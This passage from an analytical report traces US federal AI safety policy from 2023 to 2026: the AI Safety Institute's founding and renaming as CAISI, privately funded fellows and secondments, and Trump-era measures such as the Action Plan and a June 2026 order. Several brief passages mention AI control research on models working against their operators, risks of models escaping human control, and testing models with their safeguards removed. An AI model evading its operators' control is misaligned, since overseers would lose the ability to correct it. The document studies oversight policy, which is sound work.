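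Earlier in 2023, outsiders had proposed stronger federal oversight, including a licensing agency, proposed by Sam Altman, and reviews before release, proposed by Jeff Alstott. The institute could not require a company to hand over a model. Its founders may have taken the idea of testing from these proposals without the authority to require it, but the announcement does not connect the institute to any of them.

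Companies also had a reason to want a single government evaluator, since the leading developers had promised in July 2023 to let outside experts test their models. But the evidence from the institute's founding shows the government seeking the companies' participation. Raimondo told her audience in Britain that "the private sector must step up", and NIST (2023) gave interested organisations until 2 December to apply to join a research consortium. OpenAI lobbied for more money and support for the office in 2026, which helps explain why the institute survived but not why it was founded.

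Even without safety advocates, NIST would almost certainly have done some work on testing, because the order required it and the agency had already begun working on AI risk. The advocates' role in the decision to set up a separate institute is undocumented. They may have had more influence after it opened.

### Staff, agreements and tests

In February 2024 Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi of NIST as chief technology officer (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety caused trouble. He had led work at OpenAI on alignment, making models do what their developers intend. He also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about an AI catastrophe.

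VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. They feared his beliefs would damage the institute's objectivity. One source complained that managers had rushed him through hiring, and the article attributed the choice to Raimondo herself. The article relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge", did not specify whether they worked at NIST, and reported no resignations. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the order's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He also sympathised with the scientists and said it would be a shame to lose NIST's best people over one appointment.

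Raimondo confirmed Christiano in April, along with four other senior staff. If the anonymous account is right, a cabinet secretary wanted him enough to overrule objections from inside the agency. That would be better evidence of safety advocates' standing with the Biden administration than a donor's grant, though it doesn't show who recommended him to her.

In August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These voluntary agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Without them, the institute could have tested only publicly available models.

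Safety-motivated staff had less freedom over which dangers to test for, because the order had already directed NIST towards cybersecurity and biosecurity. Christiano's appointment therefore cannot explain the choice of subjects, but he could have affected the quality of the tests and who was willing to come and run them. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that by January 2025 the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, including recruits from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eighteen months later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that many people thought the office had some of the best technical talent in Washington, and gave Christiano as its example. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which is a reason to discount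 the praise a little.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress first funded the institute in the fiscal 2024 spending bill, with what Senate Democrats described as "up to $10 million". Two Republican and two Democratic senators had asked for the money, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Three of the four (Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds) were the senators whose Horizon fellows Politico had written about a few months before. That fits the network account, but it doesn't show that the fellows played any part in the request.

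Funding stayed at $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In May 2025, Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* had urged Congress to grant NIST's request for $47.7 million in additional funding to "safeguard and promote AI".

The British institute has a much larger budget than the American one. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer estimates that Britain spends almost six times as much and employs more than three times as many people. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings the American total to about $15 million. Both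 ratios imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

### The new name and the new mission

In early 2025, the institute looked likely to close. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Trump's replacement for Biden's order left the institute's future uncertain. In February, Fortune (2025) cited reports that the administration would soon fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

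That forecast was wrong. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", although the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. The table compares the founding announcement with the mission the department published under Lutnick.

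| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on AI "safety and trust", especially by evaluating the most advanced models | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Standards | Help develop standards for safety, security and testing | Write guidelines on security; help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Testing | Provide places where researchers can evaluate models | Make voluntary agreements with developers; lead unclassified evaluations |
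| Risks | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Absent |
| Foreign AI | Absent | Evaluate adversaries' systems, including for back doors, and track their adoption |
| Partners at home | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry, the military, intelligence agencies and other departments |
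| Work abroad | Align with allied institutes, including Britain's | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; seek American dominance of standards |
| Location | NIST | NIST |

Much of what Lutnick removed had mattered more to other campaigners than to safety advocates. Besides content authentication, the law firm Akin Gump's summary *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and developing privacy-preserving AI among the institute's original aims. The 2025 mission omits both but keeps the tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. Deborah Raji and other critics had feared that the catastrophic-risk groups would crowd out work on such present-day harms as discrimination and loss of privacy.

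The 2025 text is also more specific about testing. The founding announcement did not mention agreements with developers. The institute negotiated them later, and in 2025 Lutnick made them part of its mission.

Lutnick's list of risks, however, leaves out models that escape human control, which Biden's order had included in its definition of a dangerous model. The phrase "such as" leaves room to test for this risk, but "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet seen. Safety advocates also lost the promise to work with civil society and, with it, any formal role.

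Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The two texts support MacKenzie's view of the tests. Carvao has the better case on whom the office serves, since its main role is now defined by its relationship with industry.

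### What it did in 2026

CAISI expanded its work in the first half of 2026. In March it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI tools for federal offices (Smith 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). It also began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

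On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. The agreements also allow classified testing.

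But CAISI had little say in the administration's decisions about particular models. Officials put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what it could do. The decision came out of a contest among David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The companies' safety documents for these models list weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. Some of CAISI's findings may be secret, so this is weaker evidence about the quality of its work than about its public influence.

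The White House also took more control of the office. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the new agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned after a few months.

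By October the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump had told the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

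Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would alter or bury findings that the industry disliked, while others thought the recast institute might gain prominence and money. The institute still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

### Why it survived

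One explanation is that safety-motivated people built something too useful to discard. The 2026 agreements support this, because CAISI built on partnerships that the institute had made under Biden. So does the fact that Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, under an administration that had fired Burns within days. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and explained that people who can test these models could easily earn more in private companies. If such people are hard to recruit, the institute's early hires were valuable.

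The other explanation is that any administration would have wanted a technical testing office. Republicans had supported the institute before Trump returned to office. Besides Young and Rounds, Representative Jay Obernolte tried to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill in 2024, according to Brookings, and he later sponsored a bill to put CAISI into law. The administration also gave the office tasks such as examining Chinese and other foreign models and helping agencies choose AI tools, which would have required technical staff even without concerns about catastrophe.

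The second explanation seems to explain the office's survival better. An administration that kept it mainly for its safety work would probably not have suppressed its reports or left it out of the decisions on Mythos. Trump's June 2026 order also forbade agencies to require licences or approval before release (Defense One, 2026), so companies can still decline to have their models tested. The first explanation accounts for the office's abilities more convincingly. Without the people and agreements it inherited, CAISI would probably have had a slower start in testing unreleased models for biological and cyber dangers.

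That head start may have been worth a year or more of experience. It appears to have changed few decisions so far, because the officials who made the most important decisions in 2026 did not have to follow CAISI's advice.

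## Privately funded fellows and seconded staff

The government appointed its own AI specialists and also borrowed some from outside. A fellowship pays a specialist to work in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank, usually for a year or two. In a secondment, a university or nonprofit lends an employee to a federal agency. The two are funded differently and select people differently, though critics often treat them as one scheme.

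### Who pays, who chooses and who supervises

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship that critics most often connect with safety advocates. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon picks the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. Fellows then talk with possible host offices, and Horizon pays for the placement if both sides agree. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Horizon placed more than 80 people between 2022 and early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

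Other organisations pay for similar posts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) chose six AI fellows for Congress from more than 230 candidates in 2025 (Wood, 2025). TechCongress places technologists with both parties in Congress. The hosts listed in its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* include Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat.

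The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 authorises secondments. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets out the rules in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The borrowing agency and the home organisation sign a written agreement, which OPM does not have to approve. The person must have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Seconded staff may lead projects, but they may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees.

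| | Horizon fellowship | Secondment under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Horizon | The home organisation, usually; the agency may repay all, some or none of the cost |
| Who chooses | Horizon selects the fellow; fellow and host then choose each other | Agency managers, with the consent of the home organisation and the employee |
| Who supervises | The host office | The agency |

The routes can overlap, because a nonprofit can use the Act to put a fellow in an agency. Politico reported that the Act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill, but OPM's guidance describes only assignments to and from federal agencies.

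Agency managers have considerable freedom in choosing people. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined four agencies in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) and found that they recruited mostly through existing professional relationships rather than advertising. A small circle of people who know one another could therefore gain posts under the Act without anyone breaking a rule.

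### The fellows Politico found

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of "more than a dozen" AI fellows through Horizon. They worked in the three Senate offices helping the majority leader on AI, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET.

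Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, drawn from tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, a foundation with the same main donors as Open Philanthropy. Another database, Cause IQ, shows Horizon receiving only $3.9 million in contributions that year, so the two filings probably assign the money to different years. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Grantable does list several other donors, but most gave $125,000 or less. The exception is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many wealthy donors and gave $6.5 million in 2022.

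Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not draft legislation on subjects their funders have an interest in. He said Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic made the arrangement a conflict of interest. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation or its grantees. He said many of the AI policy groups it funded did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

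Zwetsloot said Horizon does not send fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. He did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. His account of the hosts' freedom is plausible because senators run their own offices and can ignore a fellow's advice.

### Ben Buchanan's secondment

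The best-documented secondment is Ben Buchanan's. Jason Matheny brought him from CSET into the White House. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported, from documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Georgetown University had kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the federal government had reimbursed it at the end of each month.

Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's White House work. Open Philanthropy's $97 million had helped build CSET, where he became known. That is real influence, but much less direct than paying a White House adviser's salary.

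Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and had followed every legal and ethics rule. Nothing the newspaper published contradicts him. The critics also object to more than the rules prohibit. Under OPM's guidance, seconded staff may not take part in a matter in which they or their home organisation have a financial interest. The guidance does not mention donors, and Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic, was a donor to the home organisation.

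Buchanan probably affected policy more than any congressional fellow in these accounts. Semafor, as cited by the Examiner, described him as "one of the key architects" of the restrictions on chip exports to China. He had that influence through a senior post that the White House chose to give him.

### Cruz's letters

In response to these reports, Senator Ted Cruz opened a formal inquiry on 1 July 2024 with letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Transportation Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In the NSF letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he noted that Biden's order required more than 100 actions, and that the White House had announced that agencies had completed everything due within 180 days while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work and suggested that it "may be" seconded staff.

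Cruz's inference is weak, because he mentions in the same letter that agencies could have paused other projects or given existing employees more work. He cited a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. He then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside, although the foundation was a charity with ties to such companies. In a footnote, he names two officials who had worked for AI companies, Paul Christiano at OpenAI and Tantum Collins at Google DeepMind. He does not say in the letter that either was on secondment, or identify any rule that a fellow wrote.

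Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better supported. GAO had found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the Act, and OPM had rejected GAO's recommendation to collect better data. Cruz asked each agency for the names, duties and written agreements of its seconded staff by 15 July. Those records would have been useful evidence, but it is unclear whether the agencies answered.

Secondment was also an old and ordinary practice. By Cruz's own account, NSF's budget request covered 1,630 seconded positions. GAO counted only 519 people starting assignments over five years at the Energy Department, NASA, the General Services Administration and parts of the Defense Department. People on these assignments made up less than 1% of civilian staff in any one year.

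His September letter to RAND went beyond staffing and asked about RAND's federal grants and contracts on AI and misinformation, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the British Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent, according to a Senate Commerce Committee release.

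### What fellows can be shown to have done

Privately funded fellows clearly had access to AI policymaking in Congress. Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows' work would include "drafting legislation".

Some of the offices described more modest roles when Politico asked. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican, said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and had since joined the staff. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his licensing plan, and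 Rounds's office did not reply. Offices have a reason to play down such help, since senators don't want it to look as though a fellow funded by a billionaire is writing their bills.

Few accounts connect a fellow to a particular piece of work:

| Programme and host | Reported work | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford; Senate Homeland Security Committee | Allison Jia worked with a team to finalise S. 4495, the PREPARED for AI Act | Which provisions were hers |
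| TechCongress; Congress | Helped organise Sam Altman's Senate hearing in May 2023 | Whether the hearing would have happened anyway |
| TechCongress; Congress | Helped draft a House antitrust report on technology monopolies | Which parts |
| Horizon; House Foreign Affairs Committee | "Supporting export controls" | Any resulting text |
| Horizon; Bureau of Industry and Security | Research on export controls and combined AI and biological risks | Whether the bureau used it |
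| Horizon; Senator Jim Banks | His office wrote the GAIN AI Act, on access to advanced chips | Whether the fellow worked on it |

The bill most clearly linked to a named fellow is S. 4495. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* describes work on it by Jia, a fellow from outside Horizon, during a summer placement. The TechCongress entries are the organisation's own claims, from *our impact*. The Washington Examiner reported the three Horizon cases, drawing two of them from profiles Horizon had published. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked about its fellow.

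None of these cases connects a fellow to an enacted rule on catastrophic AI risk. The list is surely incomplete, because congressional staff rarely sign what they draft and an office gains little by crediting a fellow. Even proof that a fellow drafted a bill would not fully establish the fellow's influence on the final law. A former legislative fellow writes in Stanford REAP's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* that bills rarely pass as first drafted.

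Safety advocates could also reach Congress without placing anyone there. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed contacts a detailed proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. That is roughly three times the number of fellows Politico counted in the article that reported the email.

### If the fellow had not come

A fellow's effect depends on who would otherwise have done the job. Suppose, for illustration, that an office has a 20% chance of introducing a bill on catastrophic risk with a safety-minded fellow, 15% with another AI specialist, and 5% with no specialist. If the office was certain to find another specialist, the fellow would raise the chance by 5 percentage points. If it was certain to find none, the fellow would raise it by 15 points. If it had an even chance of finding one, its chance of introducing the bill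 without the fellow would be 10%, so the fellow would raise it by 10 points.

In 2023 many offices would probably have had no specialist, given the shortage of technical staff that Bordelon described. Zwetsloot said offices needed experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them. He has an interest in saying so, but GAO has no such interest and has listed skills gaps in federal agencies as a high risk since 2001. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's case for funding Horizon, attributes such gaps to slow hiring and low pay.

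Paid posts were scarcer than willing people. AAAS turned away more than 220 candidates for its six AI places, and some of them could presumably have done the work if someone had paid them. Other fellowships could therefore plausibly have supplied replacements for Horizon's fellows, but they were not fully independent of Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS, enough to pay about two fellows and one fellow respectively for a year at Horizon's main salary. Without Horizon, its competitors might have had slightly fewer places to offer.

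A replacement could also have been friendlier to technology companies. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped pay for people in Biden's science office through the Act, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). But it is hard to label individuals as friendly to these companies. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow came straight from OpenAI, and Zwetsloot said some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

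Fellows from other programmes might have directed an office's attention elsewhere. The AAAS fellow in Wood's article works on AI and health. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a data scientist committed to consumer rights who worked on cybersecurity for a Senate committee. The critics Politico interviewed feared that Open Philanthropy's network was crowding out attention to present-day harms. If they are right, the fellows mainly affected which issues an office had time for, and a comparison of bill texts would hardly show that effect.

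But lawmakers also choose fellows who suit them. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Many Republicans wanted to restrict chip exports because of China's military, whatever they thought about AI catastrophe, so Banks could easily have written his bill without a fellow. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, now Trump's science adviser, as a Horizon board member. If that listing is accurate, the programme's support extended well beyond the people who wanted Biden's reporting rules.

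The fellows probably made their hosts better informed about AI and somewhat more likely to work on it, especially in 2023, when few offices had anyone else to ask. There is much less reason to think they changed what lawmakers wanted.

### What a proper test would compare

Comparing offices that had a fellow with all the others would exaggerate the fellows' effect, because an office that asks for an AI specialist already cares about AI. A better comparison group is offices that sought a fellow and did not get one, but fellows may have turned those offices down because the member was inactive on AI. The most useful cases would be placements that fell through for reasons unrelated to the office, such as a fellow falling ill or taking another job.

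Researchers could then count each office's bills, amendments and hearing questions on catastrophic risk before, during and after the placement. They should also include offices with TechCongress and AAAS fellows, to separate the effect of having a Horizon fellow from the effect of having any specialist. The people who classify the texts should not know which offices had fellows.

Small numbers would still limit the result. If six of 15 offices with fellows introduced a relevant bill, compared with three of 15 without, the rate would be twice as high for offices with fellows. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about one time in five. A convincing study would have to combine several years of placements, and Horizon would have to share the names of the offices that did not get a fellow.

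## Safety provisions under the second Trump administration

Safety advocates had few allies in President Trump's second administration. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and his adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Yet some of the advocates' ideas remained in federal policy, which suggests that their influence did not depend entirely on sympathetic officials. Compulsory reports on large models ended after January 2025, but other ideas survived in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In 2026, after a new model alarmed officials, the administration also adopted an executive order on frontier models and an accord with the companies that build them.

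### What the Action Plan contains

Within days of taking office, Trump told his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House published it on 23 July 2025. It deals mostly with removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But the text, as copied in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also has provisions on four subjects that safety advocates care about:

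- Interpretability, control and robustness: DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme on explaining why models produce their outputs, keeping them under control and making them resist attacks.
- Evaluation: CAISI would work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also check foreign models for back doors.
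- Incident response: NIST would work with industry to add AI failures to the standards that cyber response teams follow.
- Biosecurity: the government would enforce DNA screening as a condition of federal research money instead of relying on companies' word.

None of these provisions requires an AI developer to submit a model, report a training run or delay a release. The list of risks to evaluate also omits models escaping human control, which Biden's order included. The research programme might cover that danger because it includes "AI control". Safety researchers use that term for ways of limiting the harm from a model that works against its operators, but the plan does not define it.

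The plan justifies the research on military grounds. Developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and the armed forces cannot safely use an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. People worried about an AI catastrophe would want much the same research for a different reason.

### Where the provisions could have come from

The White House science office asked for public comments on the AI Action Plan in February 2025. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others, including the think tanks CNAS and CSET, had responded by the 15 March deadline. *The White House AI Action Plan*, by Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, puts the total at more than 8,000 submissions. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* lists safety and security as one of five themes that many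 organisations raised. With so many submissions, almost any provision in the plan would probably match somebody's proposal.

Interpretability had supporters outside the safety groups. *AI Action Plan RFI* was a comment by two specialists in the field, Bau and McGrath, one from a university and the other from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability techniques. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the government to favour interpretable AI when buying AI systems, and it later wrote that the plan's research proposals "echo" its own. The idea was also familiar inside the government, because DARPA had started a research programme on explainable AI in 2017.

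| Provision | Earliest match found | Who else proposed something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness research | DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017 | Bau and McGrath; the Federation of American Scientists |
| Evaluation of frontier models | Future of Life Institute, April 2023 (outside audits before release) | OpenAI, May 2023 (tests tied to licences); Jeff Alstott of RAND, September 2023; Biden's order, October 2023 |
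| Incident response | Existing federal playbooks for cyber incidents | Future of Life Institute, April 2023 (records of AI incidents) |
| DNA screening as a funding condition | National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, 2006 | J. Craig Venter Institute; Alstott; Biden's order |

The House Science Committee (2026) noted in a hearing document that an earlier bipartisan House task force had made recommendations that align with the plan, including on evaluations.

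The closest match to the plan's wording on evaluation comes from the Trump administration itself. Seven weeks before the plan appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed institute a mission with nearly the same list of risks and the same concern about back doors in foreign models. But his statement may not be the source of the plan's wording, because a first draft of the plan already existed by then.

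Dean Ball, a White House adviser for about four months, wrote most of that draft. In 2024 he had written that safety groups gained influence because nobody else showed up. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025), an interview with two legal scholars, he said the first draft was complete by the end of April or early May. The public comment period had closed about six weeks earlier, so he had time to use the comments. He and his colleagues then went through each item with the agencies until July.

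Ball had considerable power over what went into the AI Action Plan. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he explained that when agencies sent conflicting edits, the person who "holds the pen" decided between them, and that was usually him. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that everything he deeply cared about and pushed for got in. He also said the team had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the public comments to keep the plan short, and that some items outsiders might expect to have been difficult were easy because the agency concerned already wanted them.

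Ball's own views are therefore a likely source of the safety provisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, he described himself as "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still had concerns about the future. He also said he favoured measures that would reduce catastrophic risks and make ordinary AI products more reliable. Interpretability research and better evaluations both fit that description. Ball does not count as a safety advocate, but he had read and argued with safety advocates for years, and they may have persuaded him of some things. That would be influence, but comparing texts would not detect it.

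### What would show cause

A match between a comment and the plan shows only that the drafters could have used the comment. An unusual detail that appeared in one submission and then in the draft, such as a mistake or an odd choice of agency, would be better evidence. The drafters did not have to credit anyone. Bau and McGrath's submission includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution", so the drafters could have copied even a whole paragraph without citing it.

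As with Biden's order, dated drafts would help most. Ball merged the agencies' comments by hand from many Word files, which would show who added a provision, who tried to cut it and who restored it. If the first draft had no interpretability programme and DARPA added one in June, the public comments probably had little to do with it. If Ball wrote the programme in April and kept it over an agency's objection, what he had read and whom he had talked to before then would matter. Emails in which he cited a particular submission would be even stronger evidence.

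Without those records, one can only estimate what the plan would have included if safety advocates had not been involved. It would very likely still have included the DNA provision, because Trump had ordered a stricter screening policy in May. The incident response provision looks like ordinary cybersecurity work. CAISI's evaluations were an obvious inclusion because it already had testing agreements with developers, though safety-minded people had helped build the office. The interpretability programme is the most likely to reflect recent outside influence, but researchers, a company and the Pentagon all had their own reasons to want it.

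### Mythos and the talk of clearance

The administration showed little interest in new rules for AI developers in early 2026. Trump had signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. The National Law Review describes the four-page legislative framework that followed in March as sceptical of prescriptive rules and focused on demonstrable harms.

In April Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials and prompted the White House to "reverse course", according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By early May, the National Law Review reports, the administration was considering a rule that would have required companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. The rule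 would have gone further than anything in Biden's order.

Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reported calls from Sacks and technology executives. According to Fortune, the executives included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

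Accounts differ on whether the abandoned draft made its 90-day pre-release review mandatory, as The Next Web reports, or voluntary, as the law firm King & Spalding says, citing Politico. If the review was mandatory, the companies defeated a legal requirement. If it was voluntary, officials had already given up on mandatory clearance by the time Sacks called, and the lobbying mostly shortened the review. The Next Web considers the companies' objections decisive. The companies argued that mandatory testing would slow them down while Chinese competitors faced nothing similar, and would set a precedent for government control over releases.

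### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are dangerous enough to be covered. A developer can ask whether an unreleased model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses early.

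| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, as an interim rule | Those above a cyber threshold that the NSA director sets |
| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Must report on training, security and test results | May let the government examine the model |
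| Licensing | None | None, and the text forbids officials to read it as permission to create any |

Trump's order has less legal force than Biden's, but companies that take part give the government more access, because it can examine the model itself. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements also allowed this, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the order might build on CAISI's existing tests.

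The resemblance is limited. The order does not use the compute threshold that safety advocates had got into state and federal bills, and it leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, while NIST, which houses CAISI, is only consulted through the Commerce Department. That arrangement may have come from Senator Mark Warner, who King & Spalding says "reaffirmed" his support for putting the NSA in charge of such evaluations. It would also be natural for a government worried about hacking to rely on its own cybersecurity experts.

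Safety advocates welcomed the order but wanted it to go further. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its provisions on benchmarks and early access "positive steps forward" in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He urged Congress to make them mandatory.

The government had 60 days to design the review process. According to Semafor, a White House official said it finished on time, by 1 August. Officials briefed companies on 4 August but did not publish the framework. On 9 September Carson's group and 27 others, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release it. They argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that showing the rules only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory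 capture. The letter is fairly good evidence that these 28 groups, at least, had little part in the details, because groups that had helped write the framework probably wouldn't have needed to ask for a copy.

### The September accord

The next measure, an industry pledge, came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a late-September state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson and discussed concerns about AI regulation with him, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other companies.

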